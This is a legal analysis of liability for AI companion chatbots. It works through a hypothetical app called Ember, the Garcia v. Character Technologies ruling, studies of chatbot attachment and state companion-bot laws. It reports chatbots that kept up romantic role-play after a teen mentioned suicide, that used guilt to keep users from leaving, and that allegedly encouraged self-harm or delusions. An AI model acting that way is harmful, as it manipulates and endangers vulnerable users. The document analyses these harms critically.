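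The deployer's terms of service, which the user will usually have accepted, are a more serious obstacle. They may send disputes to private arbitration or limit what the user can claim, and a careful provider could require deployers to write terms that protect the provider too. Such terms might hold up against an adult user, at least on arbitration. A 15-year-old is in a stronger position because minors can generally cancel their contracts, and in some states they keep that right even after ticking a box that falsely confirms they are adults.

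## Which emotional injuries can be compensated, and can they be traced to a chatbot?

Ember's family could overcome every contractual defence and still lose because the teenager's injury was emotional. American negligence law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people physically, but no equally general duty to avoid causing emotional harm. Courts have worried that distress is easy to fake and hard to measure, and that one careless act can upset a great many people.

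Older cases dealt with these worries by requiring a physical event. Under the *impact rule*, which Florida and a few other states still apply in some form, a person can generally recover for distress only if the defendant's carelessness also involved physical contact. The *zone-of-danger rule* doesn't require contact, but the person must have been close enough to the danger to fear for their own safety. Many states also let people recover for the distress of watching an accident injure a close relative. None of these rules fits a conversation with a chatbot. Ember's user was not hit or nearly hit by anything, and a parent who reads the chats weeks later did not witness the injury as it happened.

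The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* sets out the modern rules in four sections. Section 45 defines emotional harm as an injury to a person's emotional tranquillity. Section 46 covers harm that someone inflicts intentionally or recklessly. Section 47 covers harm caused by negligence, if the defendant put the person in immediate danger of bodily harm or if the harm arose in certain activities, undertakings or relationships in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. Section 48 covers close relatives who witness a sudden and serious bodily injury.

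Ember's family would rely on the part of section 47 about relationships. The traditional example is an undertaker who mishandles a body. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts have rarely extended this duty to companies that sell products. He cites a 2011 New Jersey case in which vegetarians sued a restaurant for the distress of having eaten meat there, and lost. The duty fits a companion app better than a restaurant, because the app's deployer sells an emotional relationship, and serious distress is the most obvious risk of one. The provider could answer that it has no relationship with the user. That argument would be convincing in version C, where the deployer downloaded the model, but much less so in version D, where the provider's engineers helped build the companion.

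A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress is harder still. The defendant's conduct must be extreme and outrageous, and releasing a badly tested persona is usually only careless. The judge in *Garcia* dismissed a claim of this kind. But recklessness is enough, so a company that learned its character was ignoring suicidal children and left it unchanged could well lose.

### Which injuries are easiest to claim for?

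Death and physical self-harm are the easiest harms to seek compensation for, because they are bodily injuries and the ordinary duty of care applies. The dispute is then mostly about whether the chatbot caused them.

A diagnosed illness without physical harm is harder. The diagnosis helps to show that the injury is real, but it doesn't create a duty of care. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If he can prove the self-harm, he is in a stronger position than someone who suffered the delusions alone. Ember's 15-year-old has a severe psychological injury and no physical one, so the family would have to get past section 47. (European product law is more generous, since it covers medically recognised damage to psychological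 health.)

Dependence and isolation may not count as injuries at all. Eom and colleagues distinguish harm that has already happened from conditions that may lead to it, and they count deepening dependence as one of those conditions. Courts seldom compensate people for risk alone. Someone who spends every evening with a character instead of friends may be worse off without having suffered damage that a court would recognise. Dependence is more useful to a plaintiff as part of the explanation for a later illness.

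Grief over a companion that a company has altered or withdrawn is the weakest basis for a claim. Users described grief after Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. But a company is normally free to change or discontinue its product, and a duty to keep a character alive indefinitely would be very strange. A complaint about how the company did it, such as shutting down the app without notice, seems more reasonable. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the consequences may depend on the nature and design of the disruption. A provider that hosts the model can also cause this grief on its own, by retiring a model the deployer wanted to keep.

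### Does suicide break the chain of causation?

For most of the twentieth century, American courts usually treated suicide as a voluntary act that came between the defendant's carelessness and the death. Lawyers call this a superseding cause, and it relieved the defendant of liability for the death. In Washington State's leading case, from 1930, Harvey Arsnow's widow sued a taxi company after one of its taxis badly injured him and he later died by suicide. The court ruled against her because she could not show that he had acted in delirium or frenzy, or on an uncontrollable impulse caused by his injuries.

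Those states of mind were the main exceptions to the rule, but another covered defendants with a special responsibility for the person. In 1971 a Washington appeals court refused to apply the rule to a hospital that knew a patient was at risk of suicide, because that knowledge was the reason it had to protect him.

The Washington Supreme Court narrowed the rule in February 2026. Four people aged 17 to 27 had died by suicide using a product they bought on Amazon. Their families alleged that Amazon had known for years, from bereaved parents and Congress, that people were using the product this way, and had kept selling it without checking buyers' ages. An appeals court had rejected the claims under the old rule. Justice Whitener's opinion in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026) revived them. It held that the suicides were not a superseding cause as a matter of law, and that a jury should decide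 whether they were a foreseeable result of the sales.

Justice Mungia agreed with the result but would have abolished the rule. He argued that a person who chooses to die acts under the duress of overwhelming pain, so the choice is not voluntary in the legal sense. He would instead let juries weigh the person's share of fault.

Three weeks later, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, followed *Scott* in a similar case, *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026). The judges held that a jury could decide whether a better warning would have dissuaded one of the two people who died. They also revived the families' claim for negligently inflicted emotional distress, but only because the lower court had dismissed it along with the negligence claim. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent. Both cases were at an early stage, when courts assume the families' allegations are true.

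Defence lawyers at Reed Smith criticise *Scott* in *Scott If That Isn't Superseding Cause Then We Don't Know What Is*. They argue that the buyers had researched and planned their deaths, that no warning would have stopped them, and that the court created a duty to the entire world. They accept that a hospital may be liable when it knows a particular patient is at risk, but say that Amazon's customers were strangers to the company.

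That distinction works against companion apps. Ember's user told the character about suicidal thoughts, so the deployer's system had a specific warning about a specific child, which puts the deployer closer to the hospital's position than to Amazon's. The privacy group EPIC makes a related argument in *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed*, that a company with extensive data about its users has more insight into how they are likely to use a product. The provider of a hosted model would also have received the child's messages, but the family could rely only on the general risk in a claim against the provider of a downloaded model.

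### What have studies found about cause?

A ruling like *Scott* lets a family try to prove causation, but the research so far gives them only modest help.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran one of the largest trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine combinations of chat mode (text or voice) and conversation type, and followed them for four weeks, covering more than 300,000 messages. According to a summary of the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the assigned conditions made no overall difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. Because everyone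 in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did include an alternative. In it, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

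The best evidence about the model itself comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

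People with the warmer versions felt more understood, by about 10 points, and reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6, though feeling a little sadder is far from an illness. They also enjoyed the warm versions less over time. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet attachment kept growing, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues read this as a sign that people kept wanting the chatbot even as they liked it less, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction.

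*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these studies, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users tended to remain heavier users, to spend less time with other people in person, and to report lower well-being. The links were very small. One standard deviation more use at the start predicted a drop in well-being of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations through continued use, and no direct effect was statistically significant. The second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so it can't establish which changed first. Some people probably turn to a companion because they have already lost touch with their friends.

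None of this comes close to testing Ember. The British trial was a monitored experiment on adults, and no ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal 15-year-olds to a chatbot that ignores them.

### What can an average prove about one person?

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 teenagers like Ember's user would develop a severe illness within a year without the app, and that 15 in every 1,000 do so if they use it. The app then accounts for 5 of the 15 illnesses, so without further evidence, the chance that it caused a particular teenager's illness is one in three. A civil court requires a chance of more than one in two. Without further evidence, the chance would exceed that only if the app more than doubled the risk. Some American courts have used this doubling of risk as a threshold in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals.

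The studies don't even provide the numbers for this calculation, because they measure questionnaire scores, not the risk of illness. An average rise of 6 points could mean almost everybody became slightly sadder, or that a few people became much sadder. For the same reason, the trial with word games doesn't show that the companion harmed nobody. A rare but severe reaction would probably not show up among 183 people in three weeks.

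So a family would use the studies mainly to show that such an injury is possible, and would rely on the teenager's own history to link the injury to the chatbot. The chats might show that a bad night followed a particular reply. School records might show when the teenager stopped seeing friends, and a psychiatrist could consider other explanations.

That history can also help the company. A 16-year-old's parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI responds that the boy told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

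A user's earlier illness doesn't automatically defeat a claim. California asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, so a chatbot need not be the only cause. Tort law has also long held careless defendants liable for the full harm they cause, even when the victim was unusually fragile. But the plaintiff still has to show that the chatbot made things worse than they would have been without it. Evidence that a teenager ignored many referrals to a crisis line would help a provider argue that one more referral wouldn't have mattered.

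### Was it the model or the persona?

According to Knox and colleagues, harm from a companion can mean that the user may be worse off than with no companion, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. A family that sues over a design needs the second comparison, and has to make it separately for each company. In a claim against the deployer, the family would compare Ember with the same model without the persona. In a claim against the provider, it would keep the persona and compare Ember's model with a safer one that the provider could feasibly have built.

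Each comparison can come out either way:

| Same model, no persona | Same persona, safer model | What made the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Handles the crisis | Handles the crisis | Both; changing either would have prevented the failure |
| Handles the crisis | Fails | The persona |
| Fails | Handles the crisis | The model |
| Fails | Fails | Each was enough to cause the failure, and courts often treat both as causes |

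The top row matters most in version A. Even if the provider proves that its model behaved well until the deployer added the persona, it may still lose on causation, because an injury can have more than one cause.

Models don't give the same reply every time, so an expert would have to run the conversation repeatedly. If Ember's model missed the crisis in nine of ten runs with the persona and three of ten without it, the persona probably made the difference. If a safer model with the same persona missed it in only two of ten, the choice of model probably made the difference too. For version B or C, the expert would also test the model as it was before the retraining. These tests are possible only if somebody kept the old model, the exact system instructions and whatever the app had stored about the user.

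Responsibility for dependence is harder to divide between the companies. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps often responded to goodbyes with guilt or similar pressure to keep users talking, and that these replies prolonged conversations. They measured how long people stayed, but not whether they became ill. They also tested finished apps, so the manipulative replies could have come from the model's training or from the deployer's instructions.

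The British trial comes closer to separating the model's effect from the app's. It held the app constant and changed the model, so a provider can't plausibly say that attachment comes only from personas and log-in rewards. But the type of conversation had a larger effect than the model's warmth. People assigned to emotional topics relied on the chatbot about 9 points more than those assigned to politics, while a warm model added about 3 points compared with a cold one. The deployer usually decides whether an app invites emotional conversation. A deployer with a downloaded model could also make it warmer after its release, as the researchers did. The trial therefore shows that a model's warmth can increase attachment, but not that the company that trained the model is responsible for that warmth.

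### Should companies owe a wider duty?

Ramakrishnan thinks the present rules deny some victims a remedy that almost everyone thinks they deserve. His example is a model that engages in sexualised conversation with a child and causes the child severe distress. No accident endangered the child, and the existing exceptions for special relationships probably don't apply.

He rejects the simplest reform, a general duty on AI companies to avoid causing severe emotional distress, because it would have no sensible limit. Some users of GPT-4o described its withdrawal as a bereavement, and under a general duty a developer might have to defend lawsuits from them for retiring an old model.

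He proposes a narrower duty instead. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release a model that does things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, including the outrageous infliction of emotional distress. They would be liable only if they had been careless. He argues that many developers have already promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, that courts have created new torts before when the law fell behind ordinary moral views, and that a developer is closely connected to the wrongdoing of a system it made.

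Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, the family could take its case to a jury without expert evidence about what the developer did wrong. That would help families who can't find an independent expert, but they would still have to prove causation.

His duty has a much clearer limit than a general one, and would cover the sexualised conversation well. Ember is a less certain case, because a person who heard a child talk about suicide and carried on with a romantic game might well be acting outrageously, but a jury could also see the model's reply as a failure to notice. The duty would almost certainly not cover slow dependence on a flattering character, because being excessively agreeable is not a tort.

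The proposal also focuses on the company that trained the model. Ramakrishnan would consider more limited duties for others in the supply chain, perhaps making them liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, but his examples are testing firms, data suppliers and cloud companies. A company that writes the persona and sells the relationship shouldn't be treated as leniently. Courts could hold it liable more directly by adding companionship to the relationships that section 47 protects. They would then have to decide whether that protection covers harm from ending the relationship, since withdrawing a companion is one of the likelier ways to cause users serious distress.

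## What have the companion-app lawsuits decided about upstream companies?

The lawsuits have decided very little about upstream companies so far. In the most important ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims against Google as well as the company behind Character.AI. The case settled before anyone tested the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

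Megan Garcia sued in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Sewell died in February 2024.

The companies asked Judge Ann Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would support a claim. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) therefore describes Google's role as Garcia alleged it, and Google disputed that account.

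### What did Google allegedly supply?

Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a conversational language model called LaMDA. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Garcia alleged that Google still encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology, that they began working on their startup before they left, and that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google.

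In May 2023 Google began providing Character Technologies with cloud computing and specialised chips in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the startup's model and rehired both founders. The deal came after Sewell's death and so can't have contributed to it, but it may help show how close the companies were.

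Google replied that it had not made or distributed Character.AI and was only an investor and service provider. It also objected that five of the eight claims against it treated all the defendants as one entity. Conway agreed that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but let it stand because it gave each company adequate notice of the claims.

As a result, parts of her ruling don't separate Google's conduct from Character Technologies'. For example, she found that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She didn't explain how Google, which had not released the app, could control that risk. A later judge would have to decide separately whether a model provider could, and the answer would probably depend on whether the provider hosts the model.

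### Why did the component-part claim survive?

Conway used the same test as section 5 of the *Restatement*, which Florida's courts already apply. She first had to decide whether Google had supplied a component. She wrote that Character.AI's use of technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public would not have been enough. She cited a case in which a generic drug maker copied other companies' label, which did not make those companies component suppliers. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI's design, and Conway found that allegation sufficient.

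Conway then considered whether Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Garcia alleged that Character.AI would not have been a product without Google's chips and cloud services, and Conway found that this level of involvement supported the claim. She contrasted it with a case in which a company's work with the carmaker Saturn to design car seats did not by itself count as substantial participation. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to attach too much meaning to what the characters wrote.

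The ruling's reasoning about participation is its weakest part. A power company doesn't help design what a factory makes, even though the factory can't run without electricity. If supplying something indispensable counted as participation, every provider of a hosted model would be participating in the design of every app that uses it.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman also worried that the ruling might make any company that lets others build on its model strictly liable for the resulting harm, and that such companies would respond by keeping their models to themselves. He added that he isn't enough of an expert in product liability to know how novel the ruling was. His reading goes further than the ruling, because Garcia would still have had to prove a defect and show that it caused the death. But Conway's reasoning about cloud services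 isn't clearly limited to suppliers as close to the deployer as Google was.

### Did Google knowingly help?

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. She had to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong, and that Google actually knew about it and substantially assisted it. Being careless about what a customer is doing, or providing it with ordinary business services, is not enough.

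The main obstacle was *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 US Supreme Court decision. Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the Islamic State used their platforms. The Court ruled for the companies, which had offered the group the same services as everyone else. Conway distinguished the case on the ground that Google's services were available only to highly sophisticated customers and "were catered to fit Character Technologies' specific needs".

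NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology trade groups, challenged this distinction in a proposed brief. They argued that a company can be held liable under *Taamneh* only if it consciously and culpably participated in the wrong. They said the supposed tailoring was only Character Technologies choosing and configuring tools from Google's public range, as any business customer does. They warned that Conway's reasoning could expose companies that process payments or deliver web pages to lawsuits over what their customers build.

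The brief was right that ordinary configuration shouldn't count as tailoring. But Conway couldn't settle at that stage whether Google had done more, because the facts were in dispute. The brief also presented Google as a cloud company and left out the rest of Garcia's account, including the shared engineers and the alleged origin of the model. It did not challenge the component-part ruling.

The finding on knowledge seems more vulnerable. Conway relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA. She compared this research to a case in which a bank's investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and quickly found unusual activity. But the bank had investigated the customer committing the fraud, while Google's researchers had studied Google's own model before Character.AI existed. Goldman pointed out that Google or Character Technologies might have fixed the problems since then,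 and that evidence of this could have changed the result later in the case.

Garcia's smaller claim, for unjust enrichment, could also matter to model providers. Conway held that Google's access to models trained on users' data could not support the claim, because that benefit was indirect. But Conway let Garcia proceed on the allegation that Google also had access to the data itself, including Sewell's. The provider of a hosted model could face the same allegation if it keeps users' conversations and profits from them.

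### Is the defect in the app or in the words?

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability did not apply. Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, images or words as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

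She counted as design defects the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the programming of characters with human mannerisms. She treated the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide as a separate category. She reasoned that the design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

This division could help model providers a good deal, because the deployer handles age checks and reporting tools, while the provider mainly supplies the words. For Ember, a claim that the sign-up page let in a 15-year-old is clearly about design. A claim that the model kept up the role-play when the teenager mentioned suicide looks much more like a complaint about what the character wrote. To make this a design claim, the family would have to argue that the defect lies in how the model was built, such as a crisis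 response that one line of instructions can disable.

Conway's ruling leaves some room for that argument. She accepted the model's human-like manner as the alleged defect in Google's component, and that manner comes through almost entirely in words.

Goldman called the distinction "completely nonsensical", arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are expression too. He is right that the line is hard to draw for a language model, and harder than it was for Snapchat's Speed Filter. But some defects clearly fall on one side of it, such as a failure to check users' ages, which a lawyer can prove without quoting any of the app's replies.

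Most of Garcia's other claims survived too, including failure to warn. She alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway did not require her to show that she usually heeded warnings. Her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact for conduct to be outrageous enough, and Sewell's conversations were all through electronic devices. Even if the conduct had been outrageous, it was directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present. That second reason would not defeat a claim by a surviving teenager like Ember's user.

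### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the characters' output. Conway let the companies assert their users' rights, relying partly on a case in which a beer seller challenged a law that stopped young men, but not young women, from buying its beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive.

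Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about how social media companies moderate content. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove a particular viewpoint carries out a human choice about expression. She was less sure that the same is true when an AI tool determines on its own what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second example.

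Conway left open whether chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires, but some accounts overstate this part of her ruling. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by one of the organisations that represented the family, describes her as concluding that the output lacks this intent. The free-speech group FIRE objected even to her doubts in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that assembling words into an intelligible message is the essence of speech. Goldman made a similar objection and added that the better question is who the speaker is.

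The First Amendment question is harder when two companies are involved. Ember's deployer wrote the persona, so it made a recognisable expressive choice, much as a novelist does. But the more it claims the character's words as its own, the harder it is to blame the provider for them. The provider could argue that its training and published rules express its own views about how a model should behave. If a court accepted that, the First Amendment might protect the provider more than the deployer, because most claims against the provider concern what the model writes, while many claims against the deployer concern age checks and reminders to come back.

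Goldman thought that even a lack of age checks could not be a defect, because the First Amendment barred governments from ever requiring such checks online. About a month after Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages. The First Amendment therefore does not bar every age-check requirement, though a similar law for companion apps might not survive because they carry much more speech that minors are entitled to see.

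#### Section 230

Conway's ruling does not discuss Section 230, which protects online services only for other people's content. The law counts anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it. It therefore raises the same question of authorship, and each company would answer it differently:

- The *app deployer* could argue that the provider's model wrote the reply. This is weak if the deployer's persona shaped the reply, and weaker still if the deployer fine-tuned the model.
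- The *model provider* could argue that the reply came from the deployer's instructions and the user's messages. But the model composed sentences that neither of them had written, so this is difficult too.
- A *cloud company* that only rents out computing power has the best argument, because it neither trained the model nor wrote the instructions.

Garcia alleged that even custom characters relied mainly on Character Technologies' own programming and training data. This was her answer to a defense the company might also have argued, that its users created many of the characters.

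Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated text, but his remark isn't a ruling. The Section 230 defence also conflicts with the First Amendment argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own expression could lose Section 230 protection on the same reasoning. Goldman noticed that the defendants in *Garcia* had avoided this problem by relying on their users' right to listen, so they didn't have to say who was speaking.

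### How did the case end?

An American defendant normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. The defendants asked for an exception so they could appeal the speech and aiding-and-abetting rulings immediately. *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that Conway refused four requests from outside groups to file briefs on whether to allow the early appeal, calling such briefs unhelpful.

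Sewell's family opposed the appeal, accepting that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but arguing that answering them would do little to advance a case about negligence and wrongful death (*Family*, Mealey's, 2025). Conway refused the appeal in July 2025 because the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her ruling, and because that court would have to analyse the family's factual allegations (*Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*, MLex, 2025). That ruling therefore remains the view of one trial judge, which other courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

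A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. In one of the cases, a chatbot had allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm. The settlements were "in principle", with no published terms and no admission of liability in the filings (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

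A settlement isn't a finding that anyone was at fault. Google may have paid to avoid a trial, or to keep its internal documents about LaMDA out of court, or it may have paid very little. The most useful figure for other model providers would be how Google and Character Technologies divided the cost, and neither has published it. (Character Technologies has since filed for bankruptcy protection, in October 2026.)

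### Would the ruling apply to an ordinary model provider?

Google's alleged relationship with Character Technologies was unusually close. A typical hosted-model provider has never employed the deployer's founders and may not know the app exists.

| | Google, as Garcia alleged | An ordinary provider of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| The part | Contributed technology to a model that its former engineers developed | Supplies the whole model |
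| The service | Cloud computing tailored to one startup | Much the same service for thousands of customers |
| Knowledge of danger | Had studied the risks of LaMDA and refused to release it | Has tested its own model, but perhaps never the app |
| Financial interest | Held a note that could become shares, and later licensed the startup's model | Earns fees for use |

Three of these differences favour the ordinary provider, but the first doesn't. Garcia had to work hard to allege that Google supplied a component, whereas Ember's provider clearly did. Ember's family could therefore argue that the model itself was defective, without addressing the question of participation. *Garcia* offers little guidance on that argument, because Conway never had to decide how well a model's safeguards should withstand a customer's instructions.

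An ordinary provider's position on aiding and abetting is much closer to Twitter's than to Google's. The provider sells the same service to everyone, and it learns about the model from its tests, not about what a particular deployer is doing wrong. Even a complaint about a specific app might not make it liable, because the families in *Taamneh* lost despite alleging that the platforms knew the Islamic State was using them and failed to remove it. If a provider ignored a warning about Ember, a user's family would do better to claim negligence, which doesn't require proof that the provider knowingly joined in someone else's wrong.

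Version D of Ember, where the provider's engineers worked on the integration, is the closest to *Garcia*, and the family would have stronger facts than Garcia had. Engineers who test a persona participate in the design much more directly than a company that supplies chips.

In version C, an open-weight provider might quote Conway's remark that similarity to publicly available technology isn't enough. That remark concerned a company that may have used similar methods, but Ember's deployer downloaded the provider's actual model. The provider did supply that model, even though anyone could download it.

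### Lawsuits that divide the companies differently

The day after the settlement became public, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, accusing it of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. Kentucky also sued the founders, but not Google. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, the state also brought claims under its data-protection law over the alleged lack of age gates, parental consent and identity checks, and sought changes to the company's practices as well as money. Only the company that runs the app can add an age gate, so the state had less reason than Garcia to pursue a supplier.

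Utah had already sued Snap in June 2025, partly over My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat. Snap built My AI on models from other companies, including OpenAI, so the case has the ordinary structure that *Garcia* lacked, with an established deployer and outside model providers. But Utah sued only Snap, so the court can rule on Snap's conduct without deciding what the providers owed Snapchat's users. The case could still produce useful evidence if Snap defends itself by describing what the providers told it.

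Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports on a lawsuit by a North Carolina couple, who allege that Google negligently released a dangerous version of its Gemini chatbot on school-issued laptops. They say it drew their previously healthy 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide. Google made both the model and the chatbot, so it can't blame a persona designed by another company. It might argue that it relied on the school to supervise pupils, but a school is not an app developer, and it probably knows even less than Seewa AI's lone developer about how a model fails in a crisis.

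Microsoft faces a claim closer to the one against Google in *Garcia*. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, who then died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions, and that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. Like Google, Microsoft was an investor and a supplier of computing power. But helping decide whether to release the model is a much stronger basis for liability than supplying computing power, because it involves control over the product that allegedly caused the harm. If the estate can prove that Microsoft had this role, its claim would also avoid the objection that NetChoice and Chamber of Progress raised on behalf of ordinary cloud companies.

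Most of the family suits against OpenAI involve no separate deployer. Nolan mentions one in which the parents of a 16-year-old Californian say ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", and another in which the family of a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas says it goaded him to ignore them before his death. OpenAI both trained the model and ran the app, so it can't blame another company's system instructions, and the families don't need the component-part doctrine to hold it liable.

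These cases are the most likely to show how a jury would judge a model's response to a user in crisis. But a verdict against OpenAI could be based on the model's training, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, or missing age checks. Unless the jury has to decide on each of these separately, the provider and the deployer in the next companion-app case could each argue that the verdict was about the other's part of the product.

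## On which company do American statutes place the duty?

State legislatures have been more decisive than the courts. Their companion-chatbot laws place the duties on the "operator", meaning whoever offers the chatbot to the public. For an app like Ember, that is the deployer. Twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026, *Chatbot laws*) found that under all twelve, an organisation that makes the bot available must comply, regardless of which model it uses or who supplied the model.

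A model provider becomes an operator when it offers its own chatbot. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that California and Washington define a companion by what the chatbot can do, so their laws may cover general-purpose assistants. OpenAI could therefore owe statutory duties to people who use ChatGPT but not to people who use Ember, even if both products ran on the same model.

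### What must an operator do?

The main provisions of three of these laws are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), and AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), which reproduces New York's law.

| | California SB 243 | New York's AI companion law | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
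| Operator | Whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state | Whoever "operates for or provides" an AI companion to a user | Whoever makes a companion chatbot available, or controls access to it, for users in the state |
| Crises | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referral to crisis services | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to crisis services | Detect such messages, refer the user, and take reasonable measures against content that encourages or describes how to commit self-harm |
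| Telling users it is an AI | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours | At the start and every three hours |
| Minors | Reminders every three hours to take a break, and some limits on sexual content | No separate rules | Hourly notices, limits on sexual content, and a ban on manipulative techniques |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The state attorney general | The attorney general and some injured consumers |

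The crisis rules protect users of every age, so they apply even though Ember's 15-year-old ticked a box to get in. But California's extra rules for minors apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, and a deployer that never asks can say it didn't know. Oregon's law also covers an operator that has reason to believe a user is a minor. Colorado goes further and requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age.

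California's limits on sexual content cover only sexual images and statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct, so a romantic role-play in text could continue. Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures against romantic bonding with minors, excessive praise meant to build attachment, and displays of loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to leave. Operators must also stop the chatbot from prompting minors to return for companionship, so an automatic "I miss you" email like Seewa AI's would be hard to defend.

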